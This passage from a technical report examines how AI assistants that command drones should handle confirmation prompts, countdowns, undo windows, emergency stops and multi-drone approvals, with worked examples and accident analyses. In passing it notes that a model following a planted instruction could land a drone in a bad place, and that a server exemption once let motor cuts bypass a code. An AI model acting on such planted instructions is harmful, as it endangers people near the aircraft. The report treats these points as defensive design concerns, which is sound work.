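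Cummings and Mitchell (2008) estimated in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that such lapses reduce the number of drones one person can handle by 36%, even under management by exception.

### Experiments on consent and exception

Explicit approval is the natural alternative to a countdown, but it also fails under pressure. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried out a sound instruction inappropriately. The pilots had to agree before the automation acted, so they could have prevented every conflict by refusing.

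Pilots often didn't notice the conflicts, especially when time was short. Olson and Sarter found that pilots did worst when the fault lay in how the automation carried out an instruction, and were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. The researchers attribute the misses to poor feedback from the system and to pilots finding it hard to predict what it would do next. The equivalent error for a drone assistant is an extra step that nobody requested, such as a change to the height limit during an otherwise ordinary flight plan.

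*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), the dissertation behind this research, found that poor detection was associated with high trust in air traffic control, but also with low trust in the automated systems. Telling pilots to distrust the automation therefore might not have helped.

Comparisons between management by consent and management by exception have produced less clear results. According to Cummings and Mitchell's summary, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper reported in 2002 that people supervising up to four simulated drones performed better and understood the situation better under management by consent than under manual control or management by exception. A 2004 experiment by Ruff and other colleagues did not find this difference.

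Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment had 12 participants, recruited for their experience with drones, in the military or as pilots. Each supervised four drones that were attacking air defences. They did this in two sessions, one with seven unexpected events and the other with 13. Three participants worked at each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the participant used the veto box described earlier. At the other three levels, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves, with different kinds of help in planning.

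During the sessions, messages in a chat window removed some targets from the list. Striking one of these counted as a serious error, and participants made eight such errors. Cummings and Mitchell note that people with the veto box made more of them than people at the two middle levels, and suggest that those with the veto box had become complacent. Mitchell and colleagues, summarizing the same experiment, also report more of these "catastrophic events" under management by exception.

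The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The difference between automation levels was not statistically significant, and participants with the least automation, who fired every weapon by hand, also made more errors than the middle groups. Complacency about automatic firing can't explain their errors. Perhaps participants in both groups missed the chat messages. The experiment also doesn't compare a veto with one-tap approval, because no group had software that waited for a tap and then fired.

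The effect of workload is better supported. Seven of the eight wrong strikes happened in the busy session, where two or three changes could arrive within a minute of each other, and the difference between sessions was significant. Participants had slightly fewer chances to make the error in the quiet session, but this gap is too small to explain the seven-to-one ratio.

Management by exception did have benefits. Drones spent less time waiting for attention than under the most manual arrangement, and participants with the veto box understood the current situation better, perhaps because they had fewer buttons to press. But they were no better at predicting what would happen next, which is the skill needed to use a veto.

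In the experiments that Ruff and Calhoun review, automation did not always make people careless. In one, participants took longer over routing when it was highly automated because they were checking an aid they knew could be wrong. In a later one, participants with more automation missed a routing error that followed a series of correct routes. A countdown is weakest as a safeguard after such a series, because the command runs whether the operator agrees with it or has stopped checking.

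When participants could choose the level, their choice depended strongly on personality. Highly extraverted people tended to choose the level that carried out a recommendation unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people chose the one that required their consent. This is a reason not to let each operator choose the default for risky commands.

A veto also requires good timing. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed air traffic system that would let aircraft choose more of their own paths and have controllers manage exceptions. They briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on its rules, then explored with them what the new role would demand. The "dilemma" in the paper's subtitle also applies to a countdown. The operator can object early, when the flight may still look fine, or wait for clearer evidence and risk running out of time.

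### When a grace period is defensible

Four conditions make a grace period reasonable, and a command should meet all of them.

According to the model, most wrong commands will probably run, so the operator must be able to undo most of a command's effect. Cummings and Mitchell similarly doubt that management by exception is acceptable for releasing weapons, but consider more automation suitable for passive missions such as reconnaissance. A countdown would be a poor way to authorize changes to a live database, but a coding agent could reasonably start on a plan after a countdown if it works in a separate copy of the project, which the user can discard.

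The software must also have evidence that the operator is present. A recent touch on the panel is better evidence than an open session, which may belong to someone who left an hour ago. In the table above, the share of wrong commands stopped rises from 27% to 38% when the software knows that the operator is looking. An operator who is present can also respond if the command goes wrong after the countdown.

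A command should run automatically after a countdown only if waiting for approval could make something worse. A hovering drone uses battery power, for example, and an inspection may be useless after dark. If waiting does no harm, the software should ask for approval instead, because the countdown only adds a chance that the command will run unread.

Few countdowns should run at once. Suppose three 60-second countdowns start together and the operator needs 33 seconds for each command. The operator finishes the first at 33 seconds and is still reading the second when the other two countdowns expire, so two of the three commands run without a decision. Testing each countdown separately would not reveal this problem, because 60 seconds is ample for one command. The software can run the countdowns one after another, or require approval for every command but the first. Making all the countdowns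 longer would help only until more commands arrived.

### Undo windows

An undo window lets the command run at once and gives the operator a fixed time to reverse it. It works only for commands whose effects the software can reverse, such as moving photos to a holding folder from which anyone can restore them. The "undo" button that some email services show after the user clicks send usually offers a grace period instead. The service holds the message for a few seconds, then sends it and removes the button.

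A 30-day window gives the operator time to judge the result rather than a prediction, without delaying the command. A plan to delete "blurred photos" may look sensible on the preview panel, but the operator can see in the holding folder that half of them are sharp. Because the operator has a month to look, F(T) is close to 1.

But a longer window helps only if the operator looks. A countdown appears on the screen, whereas an operator may never open the holding folder. If so, a is zero and the longer window makes no difference. The software should therefore show a short list of recent actions at a fixed time, such as the start of each shift, with a Restore button beside each one. It should also delay permanent deletion until the list has appeared.

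Undoing a command does not undo what other people have done in the meantime. If the assistant files photos under the wrong row of panels, the operator can refile them a week later, but by then a contractor may have replaced a healthy panel. The window for undoing a command should end before anyone relies on the result, or the software should mark the result as provisional until the window ends.

Where software can completely restore the earlier state, an undo window is usually better than a countdown because it catches more errors without delaying the command. Countdowns suit a smaller group of commands whose effects are minor but not fully reversible. These are mainly changes to a task already under way, and many occur in drone flight.

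### Setting T for two commands

In the first example, drone 2 has reached the north gate and taken its three photos. One shows glare, so the assistant proposes a 200 m detour to photograph the gate from the east side. The route stays inside the geofence and passes the fixed checks on height and clearance.

The launch forecast assumed that a six-minute flight would use 15 percentage points of battery charge, or about 2.5 points a minute. If hovering uses charge at the same rate and the detour uses another three points, the drone would land with about 50% instead of 56% after a 60-second wait, well above the 25% reserve. A five-minute wait would use more than four times as much charge as the detour.

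Sixty seconds is therefore a reasonable value for T, counted from when the operator opens the proposal. If nobody opens it within 20 seconds, the drone drops the detour and flies home as planned, because no one seems to be watching. If 80% of operators decide within the minute and 76% of those judge correctly, operators will stop about 61% of wrong detours. The 80% and 76% are guesses for this task.

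Suppose that missing a useful photo means a second flight that costs $15, and that a pointless detour wastes $5. If the operator doesn't respond, the drone should then fly the proposed detour unless more than 75% of such detours are wrong. The countdown is worth the operator's time, at the earlier figure of $0.20 per prompt, only if more than about 7% of them are wrong. If later records show a lower rate, the software can fly these detours without a countdown and list them afterwards. This assumes that the clearance checks work, since a collision would cost far more than $5.

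The second command is less urgent. At 17:30, after the operator has gone home, the forecast shows strong wind for the next morning, and the assistant proposes moving the 09:00 inspection to 11:00. A countdown that started immediately would run out while the operator was away. The countdown should start when the operator signs in at 08:00, with T set to 45 minutes, so the change takes effect at 08:45.

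Almost anyone who reads the proposal can decide in that time, and the operator can move the inspection back later. But waiting may lead staff to prepare for a flight that the wind will prevent. If nobody signs in, the original 09:00 inspection stays on the schedule, but the drone remains in its dock because takeoff needs explicit approval.

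## Why takeoff and emergency commands are treated differently

The common rule requires explicit approval for both takeoff and emergency commands. There are good reasons to require it for takeoff, although the rule already fits poorly with docks that launch drones automatically. The rule is too broad for emergencies because it treats landing, where a delay can cause a crash, the same as cutting the motors, where acting too hastily can cause one.

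### The case for approving takeoff

A drone in its dock can usually wait for approval. If the operator at the solar farm takes ten minutes to approve the flight to the north gate, the photos arrive ten minutes late. Once drone 2 is in the air, waiting drains its battery, and every way of ending the flight carries some risk.

Takeoff also gives the drone energy that can hurt people. If drone 2 weighs 2 kg, it has about 785 joules of potential energy at 40 m. If its motors stopped there, it would hit the ground 2.9 seconds later at about 100 km/h, ignoring air resistance. The propellers can injure someone even before the drone leaves the dock.

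Whether a launch is safe depends partly on facts the software may not have. The Dock 3 flight manual (DJI, 2025) describes an automatic check of the equipment and of conditions such as wind, rain and temperature. A drone could pass such a check with a hairline crack in a propeller or a technician kneeling beside the dock. DroneDeploy's *Docked drone flight and upload guide* describes a launch procedure that draws on human knowledge by having customers with an enterprise account complete their organization's own checklist before the software runs its automatic one.

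An approval adds safety only if the person giving it knows something the software doesn't. An operator 200 km away sees the dock through the same camera as the software, so if the picture is out of date, the operator's approval doesn't protect a technician at the dock. In the Dock 3 manual, DJI relies more on physical measures. It tells owners to build a fence around the dock, to check that no flight is running before anyone goes inside, and to press the dock's emergency stop button after entering. If the drone is powered on but its motors are not running, pressing the button prevents takeoff, even if a distant operator has just approved one.

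That button stops the dock. A drone that is already flying finishes its task and then flies to an alternate landing site. The label should make clear that the button stops the dock, because a technician might otherwise press it to bring down a drone overhead.

### What aviation rules require

In the United States, most commercial drone flights take place under Part 107 of the aviation regulations. AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026) describes it as a rule for drones of up to 55 pounds that stay within the pilot's sight, with waivers for some flights beyond it. Part 107 makes one person, the remote pilot in command, directly responsible for the flight and the final authority over it. Before takeoff, the pilot must assess the surroundings and check that the aircraft is safe to fly. The rule does not require a confirmation step in software, so a pilot could meet these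 duties without tapping a launch button, and the tap alone would not meet them.

European law is similar but allows more automation. Under Regulation 2019/947, a company flying in the "specific" category, which includes most flights beyond the pilot's sight, must designate a remote pilot for each flight. If the flight is autonomous, the company must instead allocate the pilot's duties for every phase. Authorities normally approve such operations based on a risk assessment, and Ramos Silva and Burke name SORA as the accepted European method for doing one.

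Ramos Silva and Burke also describe draft guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that covers language models. The guidance treats a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component and allows it only at the lowest assurance level that carries any objectives. The model must not contribute to any hazard worse than a slight degradation. They conclude that an operational version of their system could not base any safety claim on the model. At the solar farm, this means the assistant's judgement that the dock is clear could not be used as safety evidence.

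In August 2025, the FAA proposed US rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, known as Part 108, which are still unfinished. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House's regulatory office has been reviewing the final text since 10 July and that the FAA has a statutory deadline of 7 December 2026. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* says Part 108 would complement Part 107 and let qualified operators make these flights without a waiver for each case.

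The proposal would also change who is accountable. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* contrasts the individual remote pilot of Part 107 with the largely autonomous flights of Part 108. Drone U's *New FAA Regulations* describes an operations supervisor, who has final authority over the safe operation of a fleet, and a flight coordinator, who oversees flights at the tactical level. If the final rule keeps these roles, the person with final authority may never see the launch screen. The law would still be a reason to make somebody responsible for each takeoff, but a weaker reason to require that person to tap a button every time.

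Ryan reports that the proposal would also require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones in some circumstances. A paraglider with no transmitter would still be missing from the solar farm's preview panel, so someone would still need to look at the sky before launch.

### Docks that launch without a tap

Many docked drones already take off without anyone approving the launch at that moment. DJI's FlightHub 2 can run inspections on a schedule or send a drone after an alert, and in August 2026 DJI made the delay between alert and dispatch adjustable down to 0 seconds. FlytBase, another maker of drone dock software, lets customers choose between the two responses described in its *Flows : Alarms*. In the automated response, the drone launches when an alarm arrives, and in the manual one, the software prompts the operator first.

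FlytBase's *Flows* recommends an automated response, with "no operator needed", for perimeter fence alarms, and a manual response for sensitive sites, where a person confirms each launch by clicking "Send drone". For police programmes that send a drone ahead of officers, DJI offers one-tap dispatch when a fixed camera detects something unusual. These are vendor features, and a police force or security company can set a stricter rule in its own policy.

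Automated launches may not be exceptions to the common rule, because a person may have approved them in advance. A manager who schedules a flight for 09:00 every day explicitly approves it, provided that the flight at 09:00 is the one the manager had in mind. How much the manager decided in advance therefore matters more than how long ago they approved the flight.

| Launch | Settled in advance | Still open at launch | Is advance approval enough? |
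|---|---|---|---|
| Daily inspection at 09:00 | Drone, route, heights, time | Weather, people near the dock | Yes, with fresh checks and a fenced dock |
| An alarm starts a planned mission | Drone, route, heights | Time, weather, people, whether the alarm is real | Yes, with the same checks |
| An alarm sends the drone to the alarm's coordinates | Drone, heights, speed | All of the above, and the destination | Only inside an area that someone has checked |
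| The AI assistant plans a flight from a request | Nothing, or only the site's limits | Everything else | No |

FlytBase already limits what can launch automatically. An alarm can start only a planned mission that belongs to the chosen site and ends with a return home, and the customer must assign the drone beforehand. These limits keep the actual flight close to the approved one.

The option to fly to the alarm's location is less restricted, because the alarm message sets the destination. Each alarm source has a web address and an authorization token, so anyone who obtained both could probably choose where the drone went. The drone also ends this flight by hovering and waiting for the operator. If nobody is there, it hovers until something else stops it, most likely a low battery. A geofence around the area where the drone may respond would limit the damage from a false or malicious alarm.

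DJI recommends a test flight on site after anyone creates or changes a route, so staff who follow this advice have already watched the drone fly its scheduled route. A route that an assistant has just drawn up is untested and may pass a mast that nobody has considered. The site can approve that route for repeated use after a test flight, but the first flight needs its own approval.

Advance approval also becomes outdated, so at the solar farm it could expire after a month, or as soon as someone changes the route, the dock or the site layout. DJI's *Wayline Management* documents an interface for other companies' software that supports part of this arrangement. A conditional mission can include a minimum battery charge and a time window for starting, and the dock checks those conditions again when it receives the order to fly. With such an approval and an added wind limit, the drone could launch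 for the 09:00 inspection before anyone had signed in, but would stay in the dock if the wind exceeded the limit.

Every takeoff still needs explicit approval, but a person can give it in advance for a defined flight with fresh checks. This exception does not cover a flight that an AI system has just created.

### Cancelling before the drone leaves

An automatic launch is easier to accept if someone can still stop it. DJI's August announcement doesn't mention a way to cancel during the dispatch delay. DJI's interface for third-party software shows what its docks can do, but FlightHub 2 may not offer the same commands as buttons.

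| Stage | What outside software can do |
|---|---|
| The task has not started | Cancel it |
| The dock is preparing the drone and setting its home point | Abort the preparation |
| The drone has taken off | Order a return, because the dock refuses to cancel |

Even with a delay of 0 seconds, the drone needs a few minutes to prepare before it takes off, according to DJI's developer support in the forum thread *下发任务后,飞机会立即起飞吗?* ("Will the aircraft take off immediately after a task is issued?"). That answer may be out of date for newer docks, but if it still holds, removing the confirmation prompt saves little time. Reviewers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 16 to 39 seconds to judge a proposal, depending on the screen, so an operator could often read the panel while the dock prepares the drone.

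A designer could use that time to obtain consent without slowing an urgent response. The alarm would start the preparation immediately, and the dock would hold the drone on the ground until the operator approved the launch. This is better than launching automatically unless the operator aborts, because the drone would already be in the air if the abort arrived a second late.

### Emergency commands that should not wait

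Drone makers already use different controls for stopping a drone's movement and stopping its motors. According to DJI's *Quick Start Guide*, the pilot presses one button for emergency braking but has to hold a combination of stick positions for two seconds to start or stop the motors. Braking by mistake only wastes a few seconds, but a pilot can lose the drone by accidentally stopping its motors.

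An AI system's emergency commands need the same separation.

| Command | Can the operator reverse it? | Effect of a delay | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | Yes | The drone keeps moving towards the hazard. | None |
| Landing | Usually, until the drone touches down | The battery runs down. | None |
| Return to launch | Yes | The battery margin shrinks. | None, if the return route is safe |
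| Parachute release | No | The drone may fall too low for the parachute to open. | A deliberate act, or a sensor on the drone that detects a fall |
| Motor cut in flight | No | Little, while the drone is under control | A deliberate act |
| Motor cut on the ground | Yes | The propellers keep spinning. | None |

Motor cut appears twice because its effect depends on the drone's height. If drone 2 tips over on landing with a technician nearby, stopping the propellers at once protects the technician. Requiring a typed confirmation for every motor cut would be dangerous in that case.

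For recovery commands, the software should act first and let the operator correct it afterwards. The reseller heliguy describes an emergency landing in FlightHub 2 where one click starts the descent, and the operator can then cancel it or steer around an obstacle.

The drone server that Ramos Silva and Burke built never blocks recovery, so its emergency-stop tool can land or return the drone without a code. Until the researchers fixed the tool on 19 August 2026, it could also cut the motors without a code, because the exemption for safe commands applied to motor cuts too. Separate tools named "land now" and "cut motors" would make this mistake easier to avoid and to spot.

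Even when a landing command is rightly exempt from confirmation, a model that misinterprets the operator or follows a planted instruction can land the drone in a bad place, and no prompt will stop it. A fixed rule about where the drone may land can reduce this risk without making the drone wait for approval. In FlightHub 2, staff can mark an area where the drone may not land automatically. According to the Dock 3 manual, a drone that has to land while inside the area first leaves it by the shortest path. If an obstacle blocks the way, the drone stops and a person has to take over. At the solar farm, the public road would be an obvious area to mark.

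Refusing a bad command also doesn't recover the drone. Under an ASTM standard for monitoring complex aircraft software, the monitor hands control to a recovery function when something goes wrong. Ramos Silva and Burke's server mostly refuses the command and does nothing more. If drone 2 is flying towards a crane and the assistant proposes a climb above the height limit, a refusal enforces the limit but leaves the drone heading for the crane.

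### Why an urgent stop cannot go through the model

A request to a language model has no guaranteed maximum response time. For an emergency stop, this is a bigger problem than the median turn of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds that Ramos Silva and Burke measured, because the stop has to work even when the provider's servers are slow.

The distance a drone covers before it stops is roughly:

```
speed × (reaction time + model time + link time) + speed² / (2 × braking)
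```

Suppose drone 2 flies at 10 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², the operator reacts in 1 second, and the link takes 0.2 seconds. These values are invented, and the table leaves out the time needed to type or speak a request.

| Route of the stop command | Model time | Distance before the drone stops |
|---|---|---|
| Button connected directly to the ground control station | 0 s | 25 m |
| Model with the fastest median | 0.6 s | 31 m |
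| Model with the slowest median | 3.1 s | 56 m |
| Any model, during a 20-second stall | 20 s | 225 m |

A designer can plan for 25 m by keeping routes at least that far from obstacles, but if the delay has no limit, no clearance is large enough.

The autopilot was also faster than the model in real flights. When Ramos Silva and Burke's test drones landed, the autopilot disarmed the motors 1.3 to 5.0 seconds before the model's own command to do so. The server's checks are much faster than the model, but that speed only helps it refuse commands. The server can intervene by itself only in missions it manages from start to finish, and even then it reads the drone's state only about every two seconds.

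DJI's Copilot has a separate Emergency Stop control that makes the drone hover. According to gnss.ae, it communicates directly with the aircraft, unlike ordinary voice or text commands. The same guide lists "Emergency stop" as a phrase that operators can type or speak to Copilot. An operator under stress may forget that the phrase and the button can reach the aircraft by different routes.

Software could remove this problem by checking each message for the word "stop" before the model receives it and sending a hover command immediately if the word appears. The request "fly to the bus stop" would then cause a needless pause, but that is a minor drawback. The check should trigger only a hover, because a word match is too imprecise to justify a motor cut.

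### Who starts the emergency action

The same command should be treated differently depending on who or what starts it. An operator who presses the landing button has already made the decision, and a second prompt only adds delay. Part 107 is consistent with this approach, since it lets the remote pilot depart from its rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires. For a motor cut, the operator needs a gesture that is hard to make by accident, such as DJI's two-second hold, and a control that doesn't depend on the AI.

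Ramos Silva and Burke used such a control, a radio kill switch, in their real flights. They used it in flight on both of their satellite-guided drones but did not test it repeatedly. Before flight, they also checked that two of their drones would land if the link failed or the battery ran low.

The autopilot starts failsafes like these when it measures a fault, so they can work even when the operator is asleep and the link is dead. Some are irreversible, such as the protection system heliguy describes, which ends flights that exceed their limits and can stop the rotors in an emergency. They are still consistent with requiring a deliberate act, because engineers chose the trigger in advance and could test it. But the trigger must be a reliable measurement, not a model's interpretation of one.

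An AI assistant has neither the operator's authority nor the failsafe's predictable timing. It can still help, for instance by noticing smoke in the camera picture that no other sensor on the drone would detect. It should be able to start a hover without asking, and also a landing or return if the place and route meet fixed safety rules. For anything irreversible, it should only alert the operator.

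Cancelling a recovery command needs approval too. If drone 2 is returning with a low battery and the assistant proposes one more photo, taking it would undo a safety measure, even if the photo itself is harmless. DJI tells operators in the Dock 3 manual not to cancel a return triggered by a low battery. If they do, the drone keeps flying until it has only enough charge to descend, and then lands wherever it is.

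### When returning home is dangerous

Return to launch can cause a collision because the drone may have to climb before it travels. DJI's default return height is 100 m. If drone 2 is photographing panels from 12 m up, underneath a power line, a return can take it straight up into the cable. The drone's cameras may not prevent this. DJI warns that fine objects such as power lines need extra attention during a return, and that the cameras cannot detect obstacles in poor light.

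DJI's remedy is to mark such a waypoint as a "no-return point". The drone then follows its planned route until it clears the marked area before climbing and heading home. This works only on planned routes with waypoints, and an assistant that creates a route would need information about the power line to mark the point. The preview panel should therefore show the emergency return path from the riskiest part of the flight as well as the normal way back.

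Wind can also make returning home worse than landing nearby, and DJI warns that the drone may not reach home if the wind is too strong. If the dock's cover has jammed, the drone needs another place to land. DJI tells owners to set an alternate landing site when they install the dock. Without one, the drone hovers above the dock until its battery is nearly empty.

Hovering or landing on the spot is sometimes a better response to a lost link than returning, but software may not offer the choice. DJI's interface for third-party software lists all three responses but currently fixes the setting at returning. The designer can still choose whether the drone abandons or continues its route when it loses the link. For the row under the power line, marking the no-return points matters more because the drone can't be set to hover if it loses the link there.

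### A lost link on the way to the gate

Suppose drone 2 is flying towards the north gate at dusk. It is 400 m from the dock, 40 m up and moving at 10 m/s when its control link fails. The site has set a return height of 55 m, below its 60 m limit. The sequence follows the Dock 3 manual for poor light. The speeds are invented, and the example assumes that the drone stays on its route until the failsafe starts.

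| Time since the link failed | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The link fails. The operator's screen shows the last known height and position. |
| 6 s | The drone is 460 m from the dock. The failsafe starts, and the drone brakes and hovers. |
| 9 s | It begins to fly back along its original route. |
| 19 s | It has covered 50 m of that route and starts to climb. |
| 24 s | It reaches 55 m and heads straight for the dock. |
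| 66 s | It arrives above the dock and descends. |
| 83 s | If the dock still has no contact with the drone, the drone hovers 5 m above the ground. |
| Later | When the battery is low, it flies to the alternate landing site. |

A confirmation prompt would serve no purpose in this sequence because no answer could reach the drone. Somebody made the important decisions before takeoff by choosing the return height and the alternate site. The operator can still help, for example by warning the technician by phone to keep away from both landing sites.

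If the link comes back after 40 seconds, the drone continues its return. The assistant might propose resuming the inspection. Resuming would cancel a recovery command, so it needs explicit approval and a new battery forecast.

A similar blank screen can have a different cause. If FlightHub 2 crashes while the drone's control link still works, DJI's manual warns that the drone continues its task until a low battery triggers its return. But if the dock loses its network connection, the drone abandons the task and returns. An operator who sees only "no data" can't tell whether drone 2 is coming home or still photographing the gate. The screen should show which connection failed whenever the software can determine it.

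### A motor cut over a public road

In the other case, drone 2 is hovering 40 m above the public road beside the solar farm when one of its motors overheats. The drone is still level and holding its height. A fixed rule in the ground control station starts a landing at a clear spot 30 m away, inside the fence. The assistant receives the same overheating warning and proposes a motor cut. In this invented example, the drone accelerates at 2 m/s² to a top speed of 5 m/s and descends at 3 m/s. The edge of the road is 4 m away.

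| Time | Drone 2 | The assistant and the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hovering over the road | The warning arrives. |
| 0.5 s | Starts towards the landing spot | The model is still processing the warning. |
| 2.5 s | Clear of the road | The model is still processing the warning. |
| 3 s | About 2 m beyond the road | The proposal to cut the motors appears. |
| 9 s | Above the landing spot, starting its descent | The operator is reading. |
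| 19 s | About 9 m above the ground | A reviewer with a typical decision time makes up their mind. |
| 22 s | On the ground, motors off | |

The operator's decision time is the median for the plain prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. If the operator approved the motor cut at 19 seconds, the drone would fall 9 m needlessly. If the software ran the proposal as soon as it appeared, the drone would fall from 40 m right beside the road.

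In a worse failure, with a motor stopped and the drone tumbling, the drone would have hit the road in about 2.9 seconds, before the assistant's proposal to cut the motors appeared. Only equipment on the drone itself, such as a parachute with its own sensor, could have reacted in time. A motor cut proposed by the assistant is therefore usually either unnecessary, because the drone is still under control, or too late. The tier table for the solar farm allowed such a proposal if the operator typed the drone's number, but leaving the command out of the assistant's tools whenever the drone is in the air would be safer.

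The operator still needs a way to cut the motors, because a drone can fail to respond to every command to land. If drone 2 were flying away towards a busy town, bringing it down in an empty field could be the least bad choice. Some drones carry extra equipment for such cases. DJI's guide specifies a flight termination system (FTS) module for drones in the European class C6.

Such a cut is difficult to time because a moving drone keeps travelling forward as it falls. At 40 m and 10 m/s, drone 2 would land about 29 m ahead of the point where its motors stopped. A control that the operator has to hold for two seconds adds another 20 m, so the operator would have to start holding it about 49 m before the intended spot. If the operator started over the last few metres of the field, the drone would land beyond it. The map should therefore show where the drone would land if the operator started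 holding the control now.

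## Approving one command for several vehicles

If the assistant misreads a request for all four drones at the solar farm, an operator who can steer only one at a time has to correct them one after another. The drones can also collide with one another, even if each route is safe on its own. With n drones, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could collide, or 6 pairs for four drones, 190 for 20 and 124,750 for 500.

### Shared and independent errors

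Suppose 20 drones take off on one command, and each has an independent 1% chance of a fault, such as a cracked propeller. The chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Suppose instead that the software plans all 20 routes from one map, which has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of an error is then 1%, but an error would send all 20 drones on the wrong route.

| Drones that go wrong | Independent errors | One shared error |
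|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 99% |
| 1 | 16.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0% |
| 3 to 19 | 0.1% | 0% |
| All 20 | Practically 0% | 1% |
| Average per launch | 0.2 drones | 0.2 drones |

A site that can handle one stray drone may have too few landing places for 20, and nobody free to redirect them. A designer who compares only the averages will not see this difference.

An AI assistant makes shared errors more likely because it interprets the request once and applies that interpretation to every drone. Worn parts and weak batteries mostly cause independent errors. At a display in Durham, England, in March 2025, one of 540 drones climbed out of formation to 196 m. Its motors then cut out automatically, and it fell into a hedge 50 m beyond the cleared area. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2025) reports that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's height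 estimate. A preview of the group's plan would not have revealed this problem. In a fleet of 540, a fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance per drone has a 42% chance of occurring in at least one drone.

### The drone show at Lake Eola

On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements flew a holiday show with 500 drones at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Soon after takeoff, drones collided and fell, and one weighing about 1 kg hit a seven-year-old in the face and chest, seriously injuring the child. Accounts of the accident do not mention an AI assistant, but the crew faced the same problem as an operator who uses one, because a few values applied to hundreds of aircraft.

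According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones at first did not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, had all 500 drones on the network about five minutes before showtime, and rebooted the whole fleet. All but two drones then showed green. The crew removed those two, armed the rest and started the countdown.

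Trouble first showed at liftoff, when the layers of drones did not rise evenly, but the plan already contained several errors by then. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a news account of the Board's later findings, describes the four in the table. The checks in the last column are this report's suggestions, not the Board's.

| Error before launch | Effect | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| The show's centre was about 5 m from the intended point. | The software gave drones the wrong flight paths, and some crossed during takeoff. | Draw the planned starting grid over the drones' measured positions. |
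| The heading was about 7° off. | The show moved about 18 m closer to the spectators. | Show the distance from the nearest flight path to the audience. |
| A change to the centre reached only 498 of the 500 drones. | Two drones had different positions from the rest. | Refuse to arm unless every drone reports the same version of the plan. |
| The geofence buffer was 5 m, not the company's new standard of 1 m. | The safety area was smaller than the company intended. | Compare the laptop's settings with the current standard. |

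The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the actual launch site. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second, independent check of critical values. The NTSB's preliminary report had described a different fault, which was that nobody had sent the file of final flight paths to the drones. WDBO does not mention that file. Under either explanation, a green light evidently showed that a drone was ready to fly but did not confirm that it had the right path.

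The starting-grid check would have been useful because it compares the plan with something outside it. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) allows for satellite position errors of up to 5 m in a fleet that included Uvify drones, the make used in Orlando. A 5 m offset in one drone could therefore be ordinary error, but the same offset in 500 drones is suspicious. It is still not conclusive, because receivers close together can share part of their error, which shifts the whole grid. But a shared shift cannot rotate the grid, so a 7° rotation should have stood out.

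The panel should also show, in metres, how far the rotation moves the drones. Turning a show by 7° moves a point 100 m from its centre by about 12 m, which few people would guess from the angle alone. The geofence did not help because the rotation had moved it too close to the audience as well.

After the drones began colliding, the pilot let the show continue because pausing took several steps and the pilot judged that recovering the drones in mid-air was riskier. The remaining drones landed without further incident. Sky Elements has since added setup time, more training, and a check by the chief pilot or a second-in-command before each show. That person would be more likely to catch a wrong centre by measuring the grid on the ground than by looking only at the same laptop.

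### What a group preview should contain

A group preview can state the common values once, show all the routes on one map, and list the drones that differ, because twenty copies of the single-drone panel would be too long to read. It might read "20 drones at 40 m, except drone 7 at 55 m; drone 12 lands with only 3 percentage points of charge above its reserve".

A list like this reveals independent errors well but cannot reveal shared ones. At Lake Eola, it could have flagged the two drones with different positions and treated the other 498 as normal. The software therefore has to compare the shared values with the operator's own words, a measured position or an earlier approved plan.

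Simple rules for dividing the work also make a group plan easier to check. *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language* (De Cubber and Doroftei, 2026) proposes a system for requests such as "send two drones to patrol the perimeter". It accepts only a fixed set of task types and assigns the drones by rules that a person can follow, such as splitting a search area into parts. Before takeoff, software checks the spacing between drones, each drone's ability to do its task, and no-fly areas, and the operator sees a summary of the planned actions. When approving a plan, an operator who knows the rules can predict where each drone should go and notice any that would go elsewhere. The design is conceptual, with no reported trials.

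BAE Systems' *How AI can help frontline drone operators* (2025) describes live trials of a language-model controller with several inexpensive air and ground vehicles. The operator speaks or types an instruction, and the system carries it out. If the software detects a possible threat, it suggests an action, which the operator can question, replace or confirm. BAE Systems mentions confirmation only for these suggestions, not for the software's interpretation of the original instruction, although a misunderstanding there would affect every vehicle. The vehicles have their own geofencing and collision avoidance, which the controller can't override. The company gives no error rates.

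Some faults appear only when the vehicles' routes are considered together, so the preview has to show how the drones depend on one another. In Ji and colleagues' simulated rescue missions, one drone relayed communications and had to stay within 400 m of the other two and 1,000 m of the base. When the system ran its first plan without confirmation, 12 of the 100 missions failed because the relay was badly placed and the link broke. Each of the three routes might look sensible by itself, but a line such as "Greatest distance from the relay: 430 m, limit 400 m" would reveal the problem.

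### Separation checks

People are bad at checking 190 pairs of routes, but software can do it instantly. The software has to compare where the drones will be at each moment, since two routes can cross safely if the drones reach the crossing a minute apart. A delayed takeoff can close that gap, so the check must run again whenever the timing changes.

Spreading drones out at random is not enough. In the swarm that Brown and Adams studied, five drones inspect a building, one for each side and one for the roof, and each first climbs to a random height between 25 and 50 m. If every height in that range is equally likely, the chance that all five end up at least 5 m apart vertically is:

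```
(1 − 4 × 5 / 25)^5 = 0.2^5 ≈ 0.03%
```

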